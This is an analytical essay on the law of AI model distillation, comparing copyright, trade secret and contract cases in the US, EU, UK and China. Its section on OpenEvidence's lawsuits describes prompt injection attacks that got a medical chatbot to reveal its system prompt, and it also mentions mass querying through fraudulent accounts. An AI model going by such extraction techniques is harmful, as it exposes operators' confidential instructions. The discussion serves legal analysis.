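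The European rule may not cover an API customer, even though what it allows sounds a lot like querying a model. The rule applies to people who have the right to use a copy of a program, and T's customers receive only the model's answers. It is also unsettled whether weights are a program.

### A specification made of answers

No court is known to have applied these cases to distillation. Accolade and Connectix both copied code and needed fair use to excuse it. By analogy, D's developer is in a better position on T's code and weights, because it copied neither and so doesn't need that defense for them. Distillation and a clean room differ more in what reaches the builder.

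| | Cloning the BIOS | Distilling T |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what examines the original | Engineers who read the code | Software that sends T questions |
| What the builder receives | A description in the engineers' words | T's answers, word for word |
| What happens to it first | A review to keep out the original's expression | Often only a filter for quality |
| Who or what builds the new product | Programmers who never saw the code | A training program, working on a base model |

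A functional specification for T would be something like "answer tax questions accurately and admit uncertainty". A developer could give that to its own staff and have them write thousands of sample answers. Training on T's answers skips this work. The student gets T's choice of words, order and examples along with whatever makes the answers useful, and nobody has separated the two.

Copyright in the output matters more for a chatbot than for most software. A BIOS returns a block of data or an error code, which nobody would consider a literary work, while a chatbot returns prose. Most of that prose has no copyright owner in the United States, but a few passages, such as memorised articles, are protected. A clean room's reviewers would try to remove those passages before the second team saw them. A distiller who collects millions of answers would have to filter them automatically, and would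 miss some.

Some kinds of distillation come closer to a clean room. If D's developer has its own model write the answers and uses T only to grade them, the student learns from scores, which contain almost none of T's expression. But a clean room protects only against copyright claims. Reed Smith warns that it is no defence to trade secret or patent claims, and it would not excuse a distiller who broke T's terms of service.

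### An AI in the clean room

A dispute over chardet, a small piece of open-source software that guesses which character encoding a text uses, has raised the question of whether a model can be the clean team. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for over a decade, published version 7.0.0 in March 2026 under the much looser MIT licence. He said he could do this because the new version was a complete rewrite, which he had made with Anthropic's Claude. The rewrite took about five days, according to Reed Smith.

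Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code far too well for this to be a clean room. Blanchard agreed that it was not one, but argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old. To show that his did not, he used JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, which found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the release before it. Willison gives a range of roughly 80% to 93% for other releases. Blanchard had also written a design document, started with an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or its stricter relative, the GPL.

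Blanchard is right that the law did not require him to use a clean room. NEC's engineer had also read Intel's microcode. But the similarity measurement proves less than he suggests. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that if a model had translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be low and most people would still say that the new code derived from the old. Pilgrim's first version of chardet was itself a hand translation of a Mozilla library from C to Python, and Blanchard had said in 2021 that he could not change chardet's licence because of the code it was originally based on.

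Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said that as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from the old versions in the new one. Looking for surviving expression seems the right approach under US law, where exposure is evidence of access but the plaintiff still has to show what the defendant took. Willison leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate, but found both sides credible.

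Claude's exposure to the old code is harder to deal with than Blanchard's. Willison found that Claude had looked at one of the old files while it worked, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude had also very likely trained on chardet, though he had no way to confirm this. A company can ask a programmer whether she has ever read the original and move her to another project if she has. An empty repository and a firm instruction don't remove what is already in a model's weights. So when the original is public code, the records of an AI clean room can show only what the model looked at during the project, not that it had never seen the code.

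A distiller does not have this problem with T's code and weights, because T's owner has never published them and no base model is likely to have trained on them. But people often post chatbot answers online, and a developer who trains on web pages will collect some of those answers. So even the developer of F, the supposedly independent model, might find it hard to swear that F had never learned anything from T.

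### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The closest US appeals decision to a distillation case concerns a search engine. Users of Ross Intelligence, a startup, typed legal questions in ordinary English and got back passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone is free to copy. To train the system, Ross needed example questions with good and bad answers. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it asked Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, for a licence. Thomson Reuters refused, and Ross hired the company LegalEase to make the training data.

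Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's system therefore learned from the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answered which question, in a process similar to distillation but with people as the teacher.

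One example from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware concerns originality. The headnote defines originality as meaning that "the work was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity". The question in the memo repeats those words when asking what originality means, but the court opinion behind the headnote words the point differently.

Judge Bibas, who heard the case in the district court, had largely left it for a jury in 2023 but changed his mind in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the 2025 ruling as the first US decision on fair use and AI training data. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could deny copying for 2,243 of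 them. The resemblance was evidence of copying in fact, like the shared constants in *Gates Rubber*. Bibas called it "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

Bibas also rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross's purpose and the effect on the market counted against Ross, while the nature of the headnotes counted in its favour. So did the amount taken, he reasoned, because Ross's users never saw a headnote.

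The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. By then Ross no longer contested that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions.

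Ross argued that training was a new purpose because it never displayed the headnotes to anyone. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build something that did the same, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also relied on *Sega* and later software cases. The court replied that those defendants had to copy to reach functional elements, whereas Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions. It said Ross used the headnotes because that was quicker, and that "ease is not a justification for copying".

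The appeals court was also stricter than Bibas about the amount taken. It found that Ross had copied more than it needed, even though the headnotes it copied were a tiny fraction of the 28 million on Westlaw.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. The objection has some force for headnotes, because there are a limited number of ways to state a rule of law accurately in a sentence or two. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, welcomed the decision. Its *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues that the reasoning threatens companies that train chatbots.

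### From headnotes to model answers

If T's answers had a copyright owner, the ruling would count against D's developer. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists ways in which Ross differed from the AI companies that authors and publishers have sued. Its system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and its product competed more directly with the source of its data. D is generative, but on competition its developer is much closer to Ross than to a company that trains a chatbot on novels, because it copies a chatbot's answers to build another chatbot.

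D's developer would probably cite *Sega* and argue that it copied the answers to study T's behaviour, which copyright does not protect and outsiders cannot study any other way. That is a better argument than Ross had. But Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's console, whereas D does not need to work with T. The developer could have paid people to write the sample answers, but used T because it was cheaper and faster, a justification the Third Circuit rejected. A court in California might be more sympathetic because of *Connectix*, where the defendant also sold a substitute for the original product.

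Buying the answers from a reseller, as E's developer did, would not help with copyright either, because the developer still copies the text when it trains. The way a developer got access could also hurt its defence. Brinsa notes that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login, and that one of its employees had posed as a lawyer in solo practice. The court said that if good faith still matters to fair use, this conduct counted against Ross. A court could treat a distiller who opens accounts under false names the same way.

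All of this depends on the answers being protected by copyright. Fair use is a defence to infringement, so a court reaches it only if the defendant copied something protected. Thomson Reuters could show that human editors had chosen which points of law to summarise and how to word them, but the owner of T can't show that a person made such choices for most of T's answers. The ruling therefore changes little for ordinary distillation under US copyright law, and matters mainly for the passages in T's answers that a person wrote.

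Even a successful claim of this kind would be about the training data. The courts in *Ross* compared headnotes with memo questions and did not have to decide whether the trained search engine was itself a copy.

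## Have courts ever found that a model is, or contains, a copy?

A Chinese court compared two AI models, found them highly similar and ruled against the company that released the second. But it relied on competition law and did not give the first model copyright protection. Courts in Munich and London have instead considered whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Their rulings matter for distillation because a student model could contain a copy of a song it learned from its teacher model without being a copy of the teacher.

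### Two cartoon effects

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offers an effect that turns users' photos and videos into cartoon characters in real time. To build it, the company had artists draw characters by hand and trained a model on the drawings and matching real-life data. Yiruike later added an animated-girl effect to its own app, B612, and Douyin sued. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided the appeal on 31 March 2025. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes the case as probably the first of its kind in China.

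The court compared the models themselves and also heard about what they did. It found them highly identical in, among other things, their architecture and the data of their convolutional layers. These layers slide small grids of weights across an image to pick out features such as edges, so the data presumably included weights. If so, the match was much better evidence of copying than the shared architecture, which two companies could have taken from the same published design. Two teams working separately would almost never end up with the same weights in the same places.

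Yiruike could still have shown that the models differed in substance, but it submitted no evidence. In practice, Douyin's comparison shifted the burden to the defendant. That seems fair, because a developer that trained its own model should have the training data, the logs and some earlier versions of the weights. The plaintiff's burden is also much lighter than the one SAS failed to meet in the Federal Circuit.

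Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, so unlike SAS, it did not need to identify protected expression. The court reasoned that Douyin had a competitive interest worth protecting because it had invested heavily in the model, and the architecture and parameters had brought it income and an advantage over its rivals. Yiruike had used them directly and without permission, which the court considered a breach of the business ethics recognised in the field. This reasoning does not require a human author or original expression, the requirements that are the main obstacles to copyright in weights.

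China's Supreme People's Court has since endorsed the approach. Xu (2025), in *The Evolving China’s Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition*, reports that the court chose eight typical unfair competition cases, including one with the same facts. Xu adds that the defendant's effects had become a substitute for the plaintiff's.

Yiruike's model, as the court saw it, resembles suspect A, the stolen model, or suspect B, its fine-tuned version. The finding does not cover D, the model distilled from T's answers, because D's developer never used T's parameters.

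### Songs in the parameters

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, has twice persuaded a Munich court that a model contains copies of songs. In the first case, it sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court ruled against it on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges did so because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it", and they thought it made no difference whether one called this storing text or learning patterns.

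The Munich court relied on the model's outputs as proof. It compared them with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the test as whether the model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar response to simple prompts without searching the web. The last condition matters because a lyric the chatbot has just looked up is not evidence of what its weights contain.

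OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that a developer may turn general information, such as syntax and common word choices, into parameters, but held that taking in entire lyrics goes beyond analysis. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

The second case extended this reasoning to music. Suno sells a service that generates songs from a short description. It did not dispute that it had trained its model on the six works at issue, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", or that it had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting around the site's technical protection. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted the service with each song's title, lyrics and style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". According to the judgment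 by Munich Regional Court I (2026), the prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm.

The test was well designed because GEMA supplied the lyrics but not the melody. The appearance of the lyrics in the output therefore proved nothing, but the court reasoned that the melody could only have come from the model, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results. GEMA had entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", then submitted the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. It held that one output per work was enough and saw no need for an expert opinion.

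The court was right that one close match can prove memorisation, but a single match says little about how often it happens. Suno produces two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts yield 352 recordings. Suppose that only one recording in a hundred contained the original melody. The chance of getting at least one such recording would be

$$1 - 0.99^{352} \approx 0.97$$

GEMA would therefore almost certainly have found its example even if the model had produced something else 99% of the time. But a model that had never learned the melody would be very unlikely to reproduce it by accident in 352 attempts, or even in many thousands. GEMA said that its other prompts for the songs had also produced infringing recordings.

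Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the court applied a test of "indirect perceptibility". It was enough that people could hear a song with the help of a music generator, even though they could not hear it by looking at the parameters. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court also compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Both formats discard some detail and store numbers that a program uses to rebuild something very close to the original.

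The MP3 comparison works as a reply to the argument that numbers cannot be a copy, but it fits less well with how a model produces output. An MP3 player needs only the file and plays the same song every time, whereas a model needs a prompt, which may contain part of the work, and usually picks at random among likely continuations. A court therefore has to work out how much of the output came from the prompt and how much from the weights, which GEMA's prompts made fairly easy.

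The judgment of 31 July 2026 orders Suno to stop reproducing the songs in Germany "by storing parameters or other data structures" in such a model. So the model on the server is itself the infringing copy, whether or not anyone prompts it for "Forever Young". The court also rejected, on all four factors, Suno's defence that training the model in the United States was fair use under US law. Suno can still appeal.

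### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite result for an image generator. Getty Images, the owner of a large photo archive, had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that Getty dropped its main copyright claims before the end of the trial, partly because it had trouble proving that the training took place in Britain. It kept a claim for secondary infringement, which required it to show that Stability had imported or dealt in an article, that the article was an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

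In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be something intangible, such as a model. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has ever contained a copy, even briefly. An earlier case, *Sony v. Ball*, had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied work. Smith found that Stable Diffusion had never held any of Getty's works, and described its weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

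According to the evidence, the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times less, so the model cannot have stored all of its training images. It could still have stored some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for thousands of compressed photographs. Smith accepted that models can memorise images that appear very often in the training data, but Getty had not alleged or proved that this had happened to any of the works in the case.

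Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the hearing at which Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all. Simmons & Simmons gave the hearing date as 10 November 2026.

American courts have said less about weights. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a group of authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Their expert could not get any of the models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books. The judge considered this when assessing market harm under fair use, but did not analyse whether the weights were a copy.

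### Evidence or definition?

| Case | When a model contains a copy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | When simple prompts can reproduce the work from the model | Long passages of lyrics, largely word for word | Copies in the parameters; under appeal |
| *GEMA v. Suno* | When the work comes out recognisably and neither chance nor steering explains it | Melodies that were not in the prompts | Copies in the parameters; not final |
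| *Getty v. Stability AI* | When the model has stored the work at some point | Nothing to show that it had memorised a Getty work | Not an infringing copy; appeal in November 2026 |

Taylor Wessing seems largely right to argue that the German and English courts differ mainly on proof. English copyright law treats storing a work electronically in any medium as copying it, and Smith discussed memorisation as something Getty might have proved. If Getty had produced a simple prompt that reliably returned one of its photographs, it would have had a much stronger case.

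Getty might have lost even with a prompt that made the model reproduce one of its photographs. The Munich court infers what a model contains from what it outputs, so such a prompt would have settled the matter there. Smith asked whether the weights store the work, and Stability could have argued that learned patterns that can produce a photograph are not a stored photograph. She did not have to rule on that argument. It would be odd to accept it, since the same could be said of a JPEG, but her description of the weights gives it some support.

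Legal scholars are also divided. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most of them, in Germany and elsewhere, regard memorisation as reproduction. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, disagrees because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critical post on the OpenAI ruling, stresses that developers make ordinary copies when preparing training data, but that the finished model is essentially a matrix of weights. The minority is right that a work is hard to locate in the parameters, but the same is true of a compressed archive, which can contain a copy of a song even though it looks like noise until the right program opens it.

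A harder problem is how much effort the extraction may take. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses a broad definition, under which a model has memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. On this view, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the copyright sense, even if a filter stops users from seeing the text.

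Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US law will be narrower. They think courts will probably find a copy only if the work is easy to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta in *Kadrey*.) Oddly, a file could then become a copy when someone finds a better prompt, even though none of its numbers has changed. The Munich rulings involved simple prompts, so they don't show how that court would treat a book that only an expert could extract.

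The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, but the court may not answer the question either. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. The court's press release of 3 November, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises the advice of Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. He recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and because the publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication and training is not such a use.

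Advocate General Szpunar also said that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional, and his advice does not bind the judges. His advice is also at least partly compatible with the Munich rulings, because a developer could be allowed to copy a song for analysis but not to keep it in the finished model. If the judges follow his recommendation, they will decide the case on the answers that Gemini generates from articles it fetches live.

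### Can a student inherit a song?

None of these cases was about distillation, so applying them to D means extending them to new facts. Suppose that T has memorised a song lyric and that D's base model was not trained on it. The simplest way for D to acquire the lyric is for T to recite it in an answer that D's developer then uses for training. The lyric is then ordinary training text, which D can memorise. D may retain little of a lyric that appears once among millions of answers, but is more likely to memorise one that T recites often. T's owner may also use filters that block recitation, and these would keep much of what T has memorised from reaching D.

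Training on T's probabilities could transfer a lyric as well. When T has memorised a lyric, it gives nearly all the probability to the correct next word, so a student that learns from those probabilities at each point is in effect training on the lyric. This requires the developer to feed both models the lyric's earlier words. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one, but the general shape of a digit is much easier to convey indirectly than several hundred words in exact order.

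Even a small loss of accuracy makes exact recitation much less likely. Take a lyric of 200 tokens, and suppose that the software picks each token at random according to D's probabilities:

| D's probability for each correct token | Chance of reciting all 200 correctly | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.90 | Less than one in a billion | 20 |

(The last column assumes that D returns to the lyric after each mistake.) If the software always picks the most probable token instead, D reproduces the lyric exactly in both cases. So whether the same weights produce an exact copy can depend on a setting outside them. This would probably not matter to a court that follows *Suno*, because a lyric with 20 wrong tokens out of 200 is still easy to recognise.

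If simple prompts do bring the lyric out of D, then under the Munich court's reasoning D's parameters are a reproduction of it. D's developer is unlikely to avoid this result by arguing that it never had the songwriter's text and only bought answers from T. EU law, in a provision that Szpunar quotes, gives authors control over "direct or indirect" reproduction, and copying through a teacher seems clearly indirect. The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for its models' outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the architecture. D's developer also chose its training data when it decided to train on T's answers.

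The text and data mining exception might not help either. The Munich court held that it does not cover memorised works, and that Suno could not have relied on it anyway because it had obtained the recordings unlawfully. A distiller who got T's answers through accounts under false names could face the same objection.

Under Smith's test, D would be an infringing copy only if it contained the lyric itself. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* highlights her holding that using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy. Showing that T contains the lyric and that D's developer used T would therefore not be enough. Someone who imported D into Britain would also escape secondary liability if they had no reason to suspect that it contained the lyric.

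Fine-tuning passes on memorised works much more directly than distillation, because the new model starts with the old one's weights. This could be a problem for developers who have never distilled a model. If an open-weight model has memorised a song, then under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that downloads the model, fine-tunes it for customer service and runs it on a German server would be storing a copy of the song, even if the company had never heard of it. Fine-tuning could weaken the memorisation, but the company would have to test the model to find out.

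A songwriter could therefore have a good claim against D, but that claim would not help T's owner. D would be a copy of the song but not of T, just as two anthologies that print the same poem are not copies of each other. The Munich test does not help T's owner if the work in question is T's weights, because no prompt will make D output them. D may have memorised some of T's answers, but most of those have no human author and so no copyright in the United States.

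T's owner might want to use the song as evidence that D learned from T. That evidence would be weak if the lyric is widely available online, because F, the independent model, could have memorised it there. It would also be awkward to present in Munich, because the owner would first have to show that T contains the lyric too.

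## Which other laws could treat a distilled model as wrongly taken?

Even if D and E had identical weights, their developers could get different results in court, because only D's developer accepted T's terms. In trade secret, contract and computer misuse cases, judges look mainly at how the defendant obtained something. How closely either model resembles T matters much less than it would in a copyright case. No court is known to have decided any of these claims against a distiller on the merits, so the answers for D and E rely on applying older rulings to new facts.

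### What about T is secret?

US federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out. The information doesn't need a human author, so the main objection to copyright in weights doesn't apply. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, writes that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the definition. T's owner would therefore have a strong case against the thief who took A. It would also have a strong case against a thief who turned A into B or C, because the law forbids using a stolen secret as well as taking it.

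The owner must also show that the defendant got or used the secret wrongfully. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to keep a secret. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering, so a company can buy a rival's machine, take it apart and use what it learns.

D's developer would argue that it did much the same with T. Tishler sees a possible difference, since a buyer who takes a machine apart has the machine, whereas T's owner chose never to release the model. But this may not help the owner much, because the less a customer receives, the harder it is to say that the customer took the secret. D's developer received only text, and Sokhansanj points out that ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account.

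Tishler calls it an open question whether breaking the terms of service turns reverse engineering into improper means. A promise not to build a competing model isn't a promise of secrecy, and customers can usually publish the answers they get. Using false names is a bigger problem for the distiller, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Even then, T's owner would have to identify a secret that the lie helped to obtain.

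The owner also has to connect the wrongdoing to the company it sues. Elon Musk's xAI failed to do this in a suit against OpenAI, which had hired eight former xAI employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, though she allowed xAI to amend it.

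### Can millions of questions take a secret that one cannot?

*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for T's owner. Compulife collected life insurance rates from insurers, often before the insurers published them, and kept them in an encrypted database. It ran a website where anyone could get quotes for free. Competitors had a bot collect more than 43 million quotes from it in four days and used them on their own sites.

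The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, held in 2020 that the competitors might have taken a trade secret even though no single quote was secret. It compared using the bot to photographing an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from a plane. Anyone flying over could see the plant, but an earlier court had still treated the photography as an improper way to discover DuPont's process. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned, in a passage Tishler quotes, that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". In 2024, after a second trial, it upheld a judgment for about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

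Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody could type that many by hand, although one busy customer might manage the average of roughly 670 per account.

Sokhansanj argues that even the broadest reading of *Compulife* would not cover distillation, because that case involved a proprietary database and copied code. According to Proskauer's *Court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret* (2024), the court stressed that automated collection can be legitimate, and that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work. The defendants never argued reverse engineering, so the court did not consider that defence, which D's developer would probably raise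 first.

A more basic weakness in the comparison is that millions of T's answers don't rebuild any of T's weights, whereas enough of the bot's quotes rebuilt part of Compulife's database, because they came from the rates in it. D's developer uses T's answers to find different weights that produce similar answers. To win, T's owner would have to persuade a court to recognise a much broader secret, such as everything T has learned, and then show that D's developer had acquired it.

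*Compulife* would fit an unauthorised version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues much better, because their queries together recovered most of a table of weights.

Courts outside the Eleventh Circuit do not have to follow its 2020 decision. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* criticises it as the first federal appeals ruling in more than five years to expand liability for automated collection. Proskauer notes that another court could decide that public availability defeats the claim.

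### Asking a chatbot for its instructions

T's system prompt, the instructions that the software places before each conversation, would be a more obvious secret for T's owner. People write these instructions, and they remain secret unless somebody gets the model to repeat them. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, filed three lawsuits that could have tested whether getting a model to reveal its system prompt is improper, but none produced a ruling on that question.

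Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) describes the first suit, against the Canadian company Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida and carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks, which are inputs written to make a model override or disclose its instructions. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without a settlement in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations in the Doximity case.

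The law firm Steptoe reports that the Doximity defendants admitted causing questions about a system prompt to reach OpenEvidence's platform. One message in the complaint asked whether a drug belonged to a class of antibiotics, then told the chatbot to give its prompt. The defendants argued that the prompt was not secret because anyone could ask for it, and that OpenEvidence had described only attempts to get it. In response, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim but kept its contract claim. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the companies settled in October 2026.

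The argument that anyone could ask for the instructions is not very convincing if the owner has trained T to refuse. *Compulife* requires only reasonable precautions, and it does not matter that the defendant got around them. But if T reveals its instructions the first time someone asks, the owner may not have taken reasonable precautions.

OpenEvidence's suit against Veracity Health came closest to distillation. It alleged that Veracity had asked OpenEvidence's chatbot more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a model that closely imitated it. OpenEvidence didn't bring a trade secret claim, and Steptoe suggests this may be because outsiders can observe a model's answers and general behaviour. That case settled too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

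### When a stolen secret helps to build a model

If T's owner proved that a secret had gone into D, a US court could order D's developer to stop using the secret and to pay for the owner's losses or hand over its own gains. The order could cover D itself if running D meant using the secret. Courts often limit the ban to the length of the head start the secret gave the defendant, so D might return to the market after a year or two.

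A company could also be ordered to delete a trained model. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The case concerned consumer protection, not trade secrets, but it shows that a remedy for improper use of data can cover the model trained on that data as well as the data itself.

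The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive goes further. It defines infringing goods as goods whose design, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully obtained, used or disclosed. The goods don't have to contain the secret. Courts can ban their production, sale, import and use, and order their recall or destruction. A company that sells them is liable if it knew, or should have known, that somebody had used the secret unlawfully.

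Suppose D's developer used deceptive prompts to extract T's hidden instructions, then trained D on them. D could count as infringing goods if the instructions significantly improved it, even though it would contain none of T's weights and perhaps not one sentence of the instructions. E could also count if its developer ignored clear signs that the reseller had obtained secret material. This rule comes closer than any US rule to treating a student model as a product of its teacher. It still requires an unlawfully obtained secret, and T's ordinary answers probably aren't one.

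It is also unclear whether a model is "goods". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods under a different directive, in a case where the customers received permanent licences. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is a harder case, because customers never receive a copy that could be recalled.

T's terms of service may matter more to a trade secret claim in Europe than in the United States. The directive permits reverse engineering, but its preamble makes an exception where the parties have agreed otherwise. Under EU copyright law, by contrast, such terms cannot stop a licensed user from studying how a program works, as the *SAS* ruling of 2012 showed.

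### Promises about outputs

A contract claim avoids most of these problems, because T's owner needs neither a secret nor a human author. The owner only has to show that D's developer accepted the terms and broke them. Tishler quotes OpenAI's terms as forbidding the use of outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models". Such a promise can matter even when copyright does not. In SAS's dispute with World Programming, a US appeals court in 2017 upheld a finding that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering.

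Developers do not always take these promises seriously. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Validation might not break a ban on training, since it can involve only comparing two models' answers. But training and validation both involve sending many questions and saving the replies, so T's owner might need the developer's internal records to show how the replies were used.

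D's developer could also argue that federal copyright law overrides (preempts) the promise. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Two US cases about data that the plaintiff did not own show how uncertain this argument is.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on a disc with a licence that forbade commercial use, and a customer put the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), however, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claim that Bright Data had broken X's terms by copying and selling public posts. The posts belonged to X's users, and the judge reasoned that X could not use its terms to create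 a private copyright system over them.

T's owner is in a similar position to both plaintiffs because it has no copyright in most of T's answers. Its best argument is that a promise not to build a competitor differs from a ban on copying, because the customer can still copy the answers for any other purpose. The *ProCD* approach seems to fit a business that knowingly accepted the terms and then broke them better, but a court in California might disagree.

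E's developer can usually ignore the contract argument, because it never accepted the terms. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists this requirement of acceptance, called privity, among the limits of contract law. T's owner could sue the reseller, if it can find the reseller. It could also sue E's developer for interfering with the contract, but it would have to prove that the developer knew of the terms and deliberately induced the reseller to break them. Proving this might be possible if the developer had ordered a particular set of answers, but it would be much harder if the developer had bought an existing collection, and close to impossible if it had found the answers on a public website.

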